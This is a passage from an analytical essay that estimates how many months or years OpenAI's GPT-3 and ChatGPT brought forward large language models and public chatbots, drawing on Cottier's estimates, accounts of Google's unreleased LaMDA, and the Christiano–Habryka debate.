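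Naver did have one reason of its own. Kang reports in *'Fruits of Supercomputer Adoption' Naver Takes a Step Closer* that it brought in a supercomputer at around the same time, in the name of "AI sovereignty". A company may have to order such a machine months ahead, so Naver could have been planning some kind of large AI project before it read about GPT-3. But a company can want a national AI industry without wanting a language model with 100 billion parameters, and the worry about depending on foreign models became much more pressing once a useful one existed.

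The timing of the imitators' models is some evidence of how close other companies were in mid-2020. A company within months of building its own GPT-3 should have finished during the following year, and nobody outside Alphabet announced such a model until Naver did. A company might have finished in secret, as DeepMind did, or gone back to enlarge its model after OpenAI published first. Still, a year without announcements makes it unlikely that several companies were about to build one.

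### How hard GPT-3 was to copy

Cottier measured how long others took to catch up with GPT-3. According to his summary for Rethink Priorities, DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper was published. It took 23 months for anyone to share a model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B. Meta had finished training it about four months before publishing it, so the intervals to the end of training are 7 and about 19 months.

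Calling Meta's OPT-175B "equally good" was also generous. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on most of their tests but did worse on average when the prompt contained examples. Cottier later accepted that it was probably much weaker overall. Meta gave access only to researchers who applied. A model that matched GPT-3 and that anyone could download took longer than 23 months to appear.

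Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle and engineering skill as the second. He estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. For an average project of this kind, he estimates that compute costs 16 times as much as salaries, with a range from 3 to 81. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to copy GPT-3 but couldn't get enough GPUs, and its largest model had 20 billion parameters.

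The second obstacle was bigger than salaries suggest, because few people had ever trained such a model. Meta, for example, had trouble training OPT-175B even though it started with OpenAI's published settings and NVIDIA's code. At the top speed that Zhang and colleagues report, its 992 GPUs could have finished in 25 days, but the run took about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. At other times the model's predictions suddenly got much worse, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments.

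Yet AI21 Labs built a model of that size with 60 employees and $35 million from investors, according to Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*. Many technology companies had far more staff and money in 2019 and didn't try. Cottier's ranking explains what slowed companies down once they wanted a model like GPT-3, but not why they wanted one. He also ranks what sped them up, putting publicity about GPT-3 ahead of donated compute and free software. That second ranking is probably more informative about a world without OpenAI's bet.

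Falling costs would eventually have made up for some of the missing publicity. Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost Meta $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier, partly because NVIDIA's newer A100 GPUs were much more efficient. At that price, a company could justify training a model of this size with much less confidence that scale would help.

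### NVIDIA and Microsoft

NVIDIA and Microsoft were the companies most likely to have built a model of GPT-3's size without OpenAI's example. Before the GPT-3 paper came out, they had built Megatron and Turing-NLG and written software for much larger models, and both had commercial reasons to continue.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also had the machines. They trained Megatron-Turing NLG on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 4,480 A100s. At the speed they measured using three-quarters of Selene, the whole run would have taken about five weeks. A model with GPT-3's training compute would have taken less than two weeks, by then a modest use of NVIDIA's own equipment.

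Megatron-Turing NLG 530B owes a lot to GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives the improvements from larger models as the motive, with GPT-3 as the leading example. The team chose its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by plotting the rates in the GPT-3 paper against the sizes of OpenAI's models and extending the pattern. It also took the number of examples for each test from that paper. Just over 60% of the training text came from the Pile, a collection made by EleutherAI, which was trying to copy GPT-3. Rewon Child, one of the NVIDIA researchers on the project, had co-written both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers.

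The two companies weren't especially fast either, despite having the tools. The newest web pages in their training data dated from January 2021, so they can't have finished training before about March, and they announced the model in October. Their observed lag is therefore 17 to 24 months from Cottier's date for the end of GPT-3's training, compared with about 14 for DeepMind. After Turing-NLG in February 2020, neither company announced a larger dense language model for 20 months, even though GPT-3 had shown in the meantime what a larger model could do.

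Microsoft's position is harder to interpret. It supplied the computers for GPT-3 and had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and as an investor it had less need for a rival model. If OpenAI had been working on something else, Microsoft might have put more effort into its own language models, but it would also have had less evidence that the effort would succeed. It's hard to say which effect would have been larger.

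If OpenAI's example saved NVIDIA and Microsoft no time, they would have had their model between March and October 2021 without it. If it saved them six months, as Cottier estimates it did for Google and DeepMind, the range becomes September 2021 to April 2022. The delay would have been longer without GPT-2, because the two companies had based their earlier models on its design. The first half of 2022 therefore seems most likely. That is close to the estimate for Google and a little later than the one for DeepMind, so NVIDIA and Microsoft would probably have been first only if Alphabet's leaders had remained unconvinced.

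## ChatGPT and the chatbots that Google did not release

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, and Google had LaMDA by January 2022 at the latest. Neither company let the general public talk to its model before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then Google had most of what it needed to build a public assistant. So how much OpenAI sped up the arrival of a public assistant depends mainly on when somebody else would have taken the risk of releasing one.

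### What Google turned down

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot that became Meena as a side project in about 2018. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023 reprinted by Fox Business, gives the fullest account of what followed. De Freitas's team wanted to release Meena, even if only in a limited way, as OpenAI had first done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, who worked on it until 2020, said they refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had barred wider releases over the years, but said only that it did so for "various reasons".

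Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. From 2020 he and De Freitas looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month for tasks like checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but executives wouldn't allow a public demonstration. Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

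Pichai asked both men to stay but wouldn't promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a start-up called Character. Its chatbot, which plays figures such as Socrates, came out in 2022.

By late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind also had a similar chatbot called LMChat, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who worked there for six years and now leads engineering on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. 凤凰网's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes what he wrote about it on X in August 2026. DeepMind could have built LMChat on Gopher.

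Blake Lemoine, who was an engineer at Google at the time, told the Journal that the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. Lemoine had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and he thinks the controversy over this claim discouraged Google from releasing it. Google fired him after he published his conversations with LaMDA, so he has a grievance, but his account doesn't make him look good.

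In September 2022 DeepMind published a paper on another chatbot, Sparrow. Two months later Google still opposed a wide release. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research there, told the Associated Press that Google didn't want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage". ChatGPT came out four weeks after that interview (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Ghahramani's remark is especially good evidence because he made it before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be, while the other witnesses were all looking back.

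### Why Google held back

The witnesses disagree about why Google didn't release a chatbot, and how long it would have waited depends on the reason. If Google was worried about mistakes and offensive answers, it would have released one once its models had improved enough. But if it was protecting its search engine, better models might have made it more reluctant, and it would have waited until a competitor forced it to release one.

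Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Google held back its chatbot because its leaders always had public relations in mind. They also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into making pro-Hitler statements in 2016. OpenAI, by contrast, released its work and dealt with complaints afterwards. Nemade is convinced that Google would not have released its technology without pressure from OpenAI. But he worked on the project only until 2020, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the decisions about LaMDA in 2021 and 2022.

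In a podcast interview covered in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked at Google, described about half his colleagues as "brutal skeptics". They expected LaMDA to make things up, cause safety problems and undermine the search business, while the other half saw it as the future of search. Sottiaux mentions only the business motive. He says Google kept LMChat back because it might compete with Search, and had a rule against DeepMind releasing anything that could disrupt Google's existing business. Jeff Dean, who still works at Google, has said instead that the company didn't think its chatbot was better than Search.

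Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division when he gave the interview, and Sottiaux works for OpenAI. Both companies look bolder if Google looks timid. Dean and Google's spokesman have the opposite interest, since a company would rather be known for high standards than for protecting its advertising revenue.

Google's behaviour after November 2022 suggests that competition mattered more than quality. ITPro mentions reports that Google was in "code red" in December 2022, with Pichai moving whole departments onto AI. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which drew partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work. The company told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google can't have solved the problem of made-up answers in ten weeks, so it must have lowered its standard.

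Google had reason to fear embarrassment. Bard's debut went badly, and Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion (虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026)). OpenAI had no search engine to protect and far less of a reputation to lose. Its leaders were also different. According to *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, most of them had spent their careers shipping products.

### How good were the unreleased chatbots?

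Suleyman claims that "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Kantrowitz goes further and calls Google's chatbot equal to ChatGPT or "perhaps better", but those are the journalist's own words, and the preview of the interview includes no quote from Nemade that supports them. Neither insider could have compared the two systems side by side at Google. Nemade had stopped working on the chatbot two years before ChatGPT came out, and Suleyman had left to found Inflection, another chatbot company, a move Windows Central dates to seven months before ChatGPT.

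The published evidence on LaMDA is less flattering. Even after fine-tuning, about a third of its messages in Google's Mount Everest test were unhelpful. Google also invited several authors to try Wordcraft, a writing assistant built on LaMDA. Some found it useful for research, such as finding a verb for what fireflies do, but the sentences it wrote were dull and full of clichés. The novelist Robin Sloan found it of little use, and told O'Brien that it kept "disappointing you" in a thousand small ways. Sloan was also unimpressed with ChatGPT as a literary assistant, so the Wordcraft trial doesn't show that LaMDA was far behind.

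Sparrow's one clear advantage was that it could cite sources for its answers. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, told Time magazine that the company might open Sparrow to a limited group of testers that year, but warned that such powerful technology required care (The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*). He had an incentive to promote a product that nobody outside the company could try. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* points out that hardly anyone had heard of Sparrow until he mentioned it.

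DeepMind had trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Some of DeepMind's experience with the method came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving had led OpenAI's first big effort to apply RLHF to language models, and finished a project there in 2019 before moving to DeepMind.

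The only evidence that LMChat was similar is Sottiaux's word. LaMDA could probably hold a conversation nearly as well as ChatGPT, but Google had shown much less evidence that it was useful for practical work. It seems Google could have closed that gap with months rather than years of further training and testing.

### Who else would have released one?

Without OpenAI, a start-up would probably have released a chatbot like ChatGPT before Google did. Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character, and Suleyman co-founded Inflection, before ChatGPT existed. All three had left Google frustrated that they couldn't release LaMDA, and they were already convinced that the public would want a chatbot.

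Character made its first release at most 13 months after it was incorporated in November 2021. If LaMDA had arrived six months later without OpenAI's bet, in line with Cottier's central estimate for Google, and its makers had lost patience just as quickly, they would have left in mid-2022 and released a chatbot by mid-2023.

This is the optimistic case. Character's product was meant for role-play, and its release in 2022 didn't make Google declare an emergency. A general assistant that people would use at work needed a stronger model and a lot of money. Suleyman and his partners raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced GPUs, but investors would have been much harder to persuade if nobody had seen GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Allowing another year to persuade them gives the middle of 2024. OpenAI's head start on the public assistant was perhaps 6 to 18 months. This estimate is less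 certain than those for the models themselves, because it depends on whether a few founders and investors would have taken the risk.

OpenAI didn't foresee ChatGPT's popularity either. The programmer Simon Willison has quoted an account of the launch in which employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. If OpenAI's own employees underestimated demand by a factor of ten, its competitors can hardly have known what they were giving up by not releasing their chatbots.

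### How much did the release speed up advanced AI?

In January 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both worry about the dangers of AI, argued over how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), arguing in part that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the web forum where the essay appeared, disagreed and pointed to the success of ChatGPT. Christiano later guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

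Habryka argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of the effect. Christiano thought ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He believed they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to treat the $10 billion as money that would never otherwise have arrived.

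Christiano also objected that investment in AI depended on many things, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the success of transformers and the release of GPT-3. If each got credit on the scale Habryka was suggesting, he argued, together they would explain "100000%" of the variation in investment, though they could explain at most 100%.

Habryka answered with a rough calculation. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He guessed that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off:

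$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

Habryka's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that, which he thought was reasonable for what he considered by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. Out of $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was happy to accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He didn't give a formula, but a simple one gets close to his numbers. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more money would save between 1 and 2.6 weeks:

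52 weeks × 0.02 ≈ 1 week

52 weeks × 0.05 ≈ 2.6 weeks

Extra money brings diminishing returns. If 1% more spending speeds up progress by only a third of 1%, the saving falls to between 0.3 and 0.9 weeks, which fits Christiano's figure for a single year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated overall that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, so he counted it three to five times as heavily. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, and because he believed the new money would add to total investment instead of displacing other spending. When an analyst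 estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Christiano then corrected his own objection, in Habryka's favour. When independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical size of an effect. Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each are enough to produce that variation:

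100 × (10 billion)² = (100 billion)²

A cause that is a tenth as large as the total variation accounts for only a hundredth of the variance. Squaring ChatGPT's share of Habryka's $50 billion to $125 billion in the same way reduces it from 8–20% to about 0.6–4%, which leaves room for many other causes just as large.

However, the correction works only for independent causes. ChatGPT could not have existed without the models that came before it, so its $10 billion overlaps with whatever credit GPT-3 gets. Adding the weeks that ChatGPT saved to the months that GPT-3 saved counts part of the same effect twice.

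The dollar figures are weak too. Another commenter calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion in a year would need about 55,000 extra people, or a quarter to a half of its workforce, at $900,000 each for salary and equipment. The commenter thought $50 billion was more realistic for all the major companies together. A smaller total would make it harder to believe that ChatGPT added $10 billion, but if it did, the increase would be much more than 5%, and ChatGPT would have saved more time.

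Christiano is probably right that the delay would have been short if OpenAI had merely kept ChatGPT to itself. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have attracted the same money, ChatGPT brought forward only 15 weeks of extra spending, and even without diminishing returns that saves only two to five days:

15 weeks × 0.02 to 0.05 ≈ 0.3 to 0.75 weeks

But without OpenAI's bet there would have been no GPT-4 either. People would have gone on underestimating language models until Character, Inflection or somebody else released a chatbot good enough to change their minds, so both men's estimates are probably too low for a world without the bet.

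## What the cases imply about the size of the head start

A head start is the observed lag plus the example effect, and the example effect is much harder to estimate. Several estimates above rely on Cottier's figure for DeepMind and Google (six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months), so their reliability depends partly on how Cottier arrived at it.

### How Cottier arrived at six months

Cottier first estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months early, then lowered the figure for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models like BERT, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Interest in models trained on general text had also been growing at the leading laboratories since 2018, and he thought the trend didn't fully reflect this.

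Cottier did not give a lower estimate because the safety researcher had guessed about a year and Irving remembered an "organizational push." He made the interval wide because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

He also considered the publicity. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks after the paper came out. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked about a week later, when early users were showing off computer code that GPT-3 had written. If the publicity persuaded DeepMind's leaders, they had little more than three months to act on it before Gopher's training began in November.

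Cottier should arguably have started from four months rather than 11 and adjusted from there. The 11 months are how long the world would otherwise have waited for a model like GPT-3. That is the whole head start, and the effect of GPT-3's example is only part of it. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so if a comparable model would otherwise have arrived after 11 months, GPT-3's example saved DeepMind only four.

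Mallaby's later account of Hassabis, by contrast, suggests that OpenAI's bet advanced the arrival of large language models by perhaps a year. Six months is a reasonable compromise, but that estimate is one person's judgement.

Cottier also uses the six months in a second way that doesn't fit the dates. He writes that if OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3 and its paper on scaling laws, another developer would have needed six months to build a model with GPT-3's abilities. Six months from May 2020 is November 2020, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher, even though DeepMind had OpenAI's example to help it. The figure makes sense only if it is added to the date on which a rival actually finished.

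### Adding the six months to Gopher's lag

Counting from the GPT-3 paper, the sum for DeepMind is:

7 months of lag + 6 months of example effect = 13 months

Cottier's interval gives a range of 8 to 25 months.

The 13 months is weaker confirmation of the 11 months from the compute trend than it appears, because the two figures are far from independent. Cottier derived the six months from the 11, and he used the safety researcher's remark in both. Only Gopher's completion date is separate evidence. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the trend gives a publication date and the sum gives the end of a training run. If DeepMind had then spent three months on testing and writing, as Cottier assumes for GPT-3, its paper would have come out 16 months after OpenAI's.

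The sum grows if the count starts earlier, from Cottier's dates for when OpenAI could have published GPT-3 and when it finished training it.

| Counting from | Gopher's lag | With six months added | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 7 months | 13 months | 8 to 25 months |
| Earliest likely paper, January 2020 | 11 months | 17 months | 12 to 29 months |
| End of GPT-3's training, October 2019 | 14 months | 20 months | 15 to 32 months |

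In every row, DeepMind would have finished in June 2021 without OpenAI's example, and only the starting point differs. OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself for months, which gave rivals less time to react but didn't change when they would have built such a model on their own. If OpenAI had published in January, DeepMind might have finished Gopher sooner. The lag would then have been shorter and the example effect longer by the same amount, so the total would still have been 17 months.

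The last row is the fairest comparison, but it also depends most on Cottier's guess about October 2019.

### Why several rivals shorten the wait

The calculation for DeepMind leaves out the other rivals, any of which might have finished first. Suppose two rivals would each finish at a random time between 6 and 24 months after OpenAI, with every date equally likely. On average, each would finish 15 months after OpenAI, but the first of them to finish would do so after only 12 months.

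By month 12, each rival has a one-in-three chance of having finished. The chance that at least one has finished is higher:

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

With n independent rivals, the average wait for the first is:

6 + 18 / (n + 1) months

That gives an average head start of 15 months with one rival, 12 with two and 10.5 with three. If the same doubts held back all the rivals and they would always have finished in the same month, the average would be 15 months for any number of rivals.

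The real rivals were unequal. The dates below come from the preceding sections and assume that GPT-2 still existed.

| Rival | Early date | Most likely | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | March 2021 | Late 2021 | December 2022 |
| Google | May 2021 | Early 2022 | July 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Microsoft | March 2021 | First half of 2022 | April 2023 |

The late date for NVIDIA and Microsoft adds 18 months, the top of Cottier's range, to their announcement in October 2021.

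A rough way to combine these dates is to assume that each rival's chance of finishing in a given month rises steadily from the early date to the most likely one, then falls steadily to the late one. On average, DeepMind alone would then have finished about 27 months after OpenAI, counting from October 2019. If the three rivals' finishing dates were independent, the first would have come after 24 or 25 months on average. If all three would have been early or late together, DeepMind would always have finished first, so the average would stay at about 27 months.

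Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft shorten the expected wait by only two or three months, because DeepMind was already the most likely to finish first. They matter more as a safeguard against a delay at DeepMind. If Hassabis had kept doubting language models until the end of 2022, one of the other three would probably have finished before DeepMind.

### Conviction or inevitability?

An estimate of about two years lies between two positions that people took in 2020. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, the money and the people but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought that Google Brain was too focused on practical uses, and that DeepMind meant to work out the parts of an artificial brain one by one, which might take another decade or two. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that with a smaller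 budget, so it lost little by betting on size. The former DeepMind employee's essay, *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, adds that many people in 2019 thought OpenAI lacked a clear focus, which gave it something to prove.

Branwen's favourite precedent was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. A graduate student trained it on two graphics cards that had sold for $500 each. Many companies could have paid for such an experiment years earlier, but none did. As a rule of thumb, Branwen proposed that somebody attempts a project like this once resources multiplied by fanaticism passes a certain threshold, so a laboratory with few fanatics has to wait until the project is cheap.

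Others replied that a company didn't have to believe anything about the nature of intelligence to spend less than $5 million on a better product. NVIDIA had trained Megatron almost as an afterthought. Hardware was getting cheaper, and companies would keep enlarging their models with each new paper. Yet even the commenter who argued this at greatest length conceded that OpenAI's boldness might have put it a few years ahead, so the two sides' forecasts were closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Branwen answered that a few years could decide who got to advanced AI first.

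Branwen's rule can be turned into a rough number. By Cottier's estimates, the price of the final training run fell from $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, or about 2.7-fold a year. If OpenAI was willing to pay k times as much as a rival for the same model, the rival would have had to wait t years for the price to fall far enough:

t = ln k / ln 2.7

A rival willing to pay half as much would wait about eight months, one willing to pay a tenth would wait 28 months, and one willing to pay a hundredth would wait more than four and a half years. The price would probably have fallen more slowly without GPT-3, because Meta used OpenAI's published settings.

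On this view, the dispute is about how much less other developers would have spent than OpenAI did. Google used about a third as much compute on Meena as OpenAI used on GPT-3, which suggests that without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived about a year later. But Google wanted a chatbot, and might have spent much less on a model with no particular purpose.

Branwen's reaction to the earlier models supports his case. Before GPT-3, he took the results from T5, Megatron, Meena and Turing-NLG as signs that the gains from size were beginning to shrink, and thought it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. He was unusually sympathetic to scaling, so the people who controlled budgets at Google and NVIDIA could easily have drawn the same conclusion from their own results.

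Branwen's forecasts of how rivals would respond to GPT-3 were much worse. He thought few organizations would change their approach. On 26 October 2020 he noted that nobody had yet produced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG. Within about five weeks, DeepMind began training Gopher. Two years after GPT-3, he observed in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organizations had built their own versions and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritizing scale.

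This quick response doesn't show that the rivals would have moved quickly without GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be built. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way" to it. DeepMind and Google learned from GPT-3 that their problem had an answer.

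Work that began before the GPT-3 paper is better evidence. Google had trained Meena, and Irving's colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models, so it is hard to believe that large language models would have arrived five or ten years later without OpenAI's bet. A delay of only a few months is almost as implausible, given Hassabis's doubts and the way Google shared out its chips.

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen put more weight on hardware. He said researchers had published something like ResNets, a design for very deep networks, in 1988, but it worked only at a scale too small to be useful, and the idea didn't become practical until 2015. He also said most people had forgotten a 2017 Baidu paper that found steady gains from scale. So OpenAI wasn't the only source of evidence for its bet, and somebody else could have acted on that evidence as chips became cheaper.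 On this account, large language models couldn't have arrived before the hardware allowed, but how soon somebody acted after that depended on conviction.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, treat invention as much closer to inevitable. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and whose work is easier to defend if somebody else would do it anyway. They argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. They think large language models fit this pattern. From NVIDIA's revenue, they estimate that enough compute for a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

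That example is weak evidence about OpenAI's head start. OpenAI trained GPT-4 after its bet had succeeded, so the date doesn't show how long anyone else would have taken. The two-year gap between what was possible and what OpenAI did is also as long as the disputed head start. No one has shown that another group independently developed a model like GPT-3 at the same time, as Elisha Gray did with the telephone. The nearest rival finished 14 months later and knew about GPT-3 by then. Cottier looked for independent discovery among the later models and concluded that it had played no significant part.

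Turc told Cottier that somebody else would "inevitably" have reached GPT-3's scale, but that she couldn't make an educated guess about when. The history of the telephone supports her view that somebody else would have done it, but doesn't help estimate how much later. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people can delay a technology.

Their critics object mainly to the idea that society has no choice. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit says in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Either objection could be right whether OpenAI was two months or two years ahead.

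### Ranges for scale, prompting and the public assistant

The ranges below are a synthesis of the cases and do not appear in any source. They apply to a world in which OpenAI made neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3.

| What OpenAI brought forward | Reasonable range | Most likely | Measured between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-3-scale model | 1.5 to 3 years | About 2 years | Ends of training |
| Few-shot prompting at that scale | 1.5 to 4 years | About 2.5 years | Discoveries inside each laboratory |
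| A public assistant | 6 to 18 months | About a year | Public releases |

Cottier's example effect implies a head start of 20 months, and the dates for the separate rivals imply 24 or 25. Without GPT-2, the wait would have been several months longer, though any OpenAI researchers who left to try the idea elsewhere would have shortened it. Counting from the GPT-3 paper takes seven months off each figure, which leaves 13 months for the first and about a year and a half for the second.

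Few-shot prompting could have arrived with the first large model or up to a year later. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats the ability as an automatic result of training a big enough network on varied enough text. Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind had been surprised when a similar ability appeared in systems that learned from rewards, and he said "you can't avoid this happening". DeepMind therefore had people who might have recognized the ability in a language model.

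But somebody had to try it, because, as Branwen points out, GPT-3's scores on many standard tests gave little hint of how inventive its writing was. Google tended to fine-tune its models, so half a year is a guess at the typical extra delay.

The estimate for the assistant starts from the previous section's conclusion that start-ups would probably have released one between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Google might have been as quick. In October 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He later explained that the internal version still gave risky answers and needed more training on human feedback (The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*, 2026).

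A few more months of such training could well have been enough. But Pichai was describing a Google that already had LaMDA, and he has an interest in making the gap sound small. If LaMDA had come six months later, his few months would have become most of a year, and Google would have launched in autumn 2023. That also assumes Google would have overcome its fear of embarrassment without pressure from a competitor.

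In May 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let people use their models directly, and that start-ups would produce the striking applications. He has since called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT panicked the big companies into releasing their own chatbots. Without ChatGPT, he might have been right for another year or more.

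## Whether an earlier GPT-3 brought forward later AI and the race

GPT-3 probably arrived about two years sooner than a model of its size would have without OpenAI's bet. It doesn't follow that every later system arrived two years sooner too. Carry-over is the share of a head start at one milestone that survives at a later one:

carry-over = head start at the later milestone / head start at the earlier milestone

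If GPT-3 came 12 months early and some more advanced system then came 3 months early, the carry-over would be 25%.

### How much of a head start survives

Suppose the later system needs 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, no company will ever spend more than a fixed sum on training, and chips get cheaper at a rate that doesn't depend on language models. Then somebody can build the system as soon as the fixed sum buys enough compute, regardless of when GPT-3 came out. A world that got GPT-3 a year late would skip some of the models in between and have the later system in the same month.

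Now suppose companies spend almost nothing on large language models until GPT-3 shows that they are worth having, and that spending, hiring and chip orders all start growing then. If the later system takes six years from that point, regardless of when GPT-3 appears, then getting GPT-3 12 months earlier also brings the later system forward by 12 months. The carry-over is 100%.

Reality probably lies in between, and a simple calculation shows roughly where. Say that spending on the largest training runs triples every year once GPT-3 exists, while a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year whatever OpenAI does. Compute then grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the rates that Epoch AI has measured. If GPT-3 appears in year s, the compute that a developer can afford in year t is proportional to:

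3ᵗ⁻ˢ × 1.5ᵗ

Moving GPT-3 back by a year makes this three times smaller at every later date. At 4.5-fold growth, the world needs ln 3 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.73 years to make up the difference, so about 9 of the 12 months survive. More generally:

carry-over = ln (yearly growth that GPT-3 set off) / ln (total yearly growth)

Better training methods reduce the share of the head start that survives if researchers would have found them anyway. If methods double what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, total growth is ninefold a year and the surviving share is ln 3 / ln 9, or half. A yearly doubling would account for just under a third of progress, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much methods have contributed. But many of these methods came from people who were studying large language models because of GPT-3, so part of that growth should be attributed to GPT-3. On these assumptions,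 between 50% and 73% of the head start survives.

Spending can't triple every year forever, though. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. If that figure tripled every year, it would reach almost $9 billion after six years and about $236 billion after nine. Once spending has hit the same limit with or without the early start, progress comes only from cheaper chips and better methods, and the head start fades as in the first case.

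It is also unclear which head start to use, because much of the money came after ChatGPT, and OpenAI advanced the public assistant by only about a year. Taking 50% to 73% of a head start of one to two years gives 6 to 18 months. That is a reasonable guess at how far OpenAI's bet brought forward the AI systems of the following years, though the growth rates behind it are round numbers. Christiano and Habryka's estimates were in weeks, but they covered only the release of ChatGPT.

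### Was compute or insight the limit?

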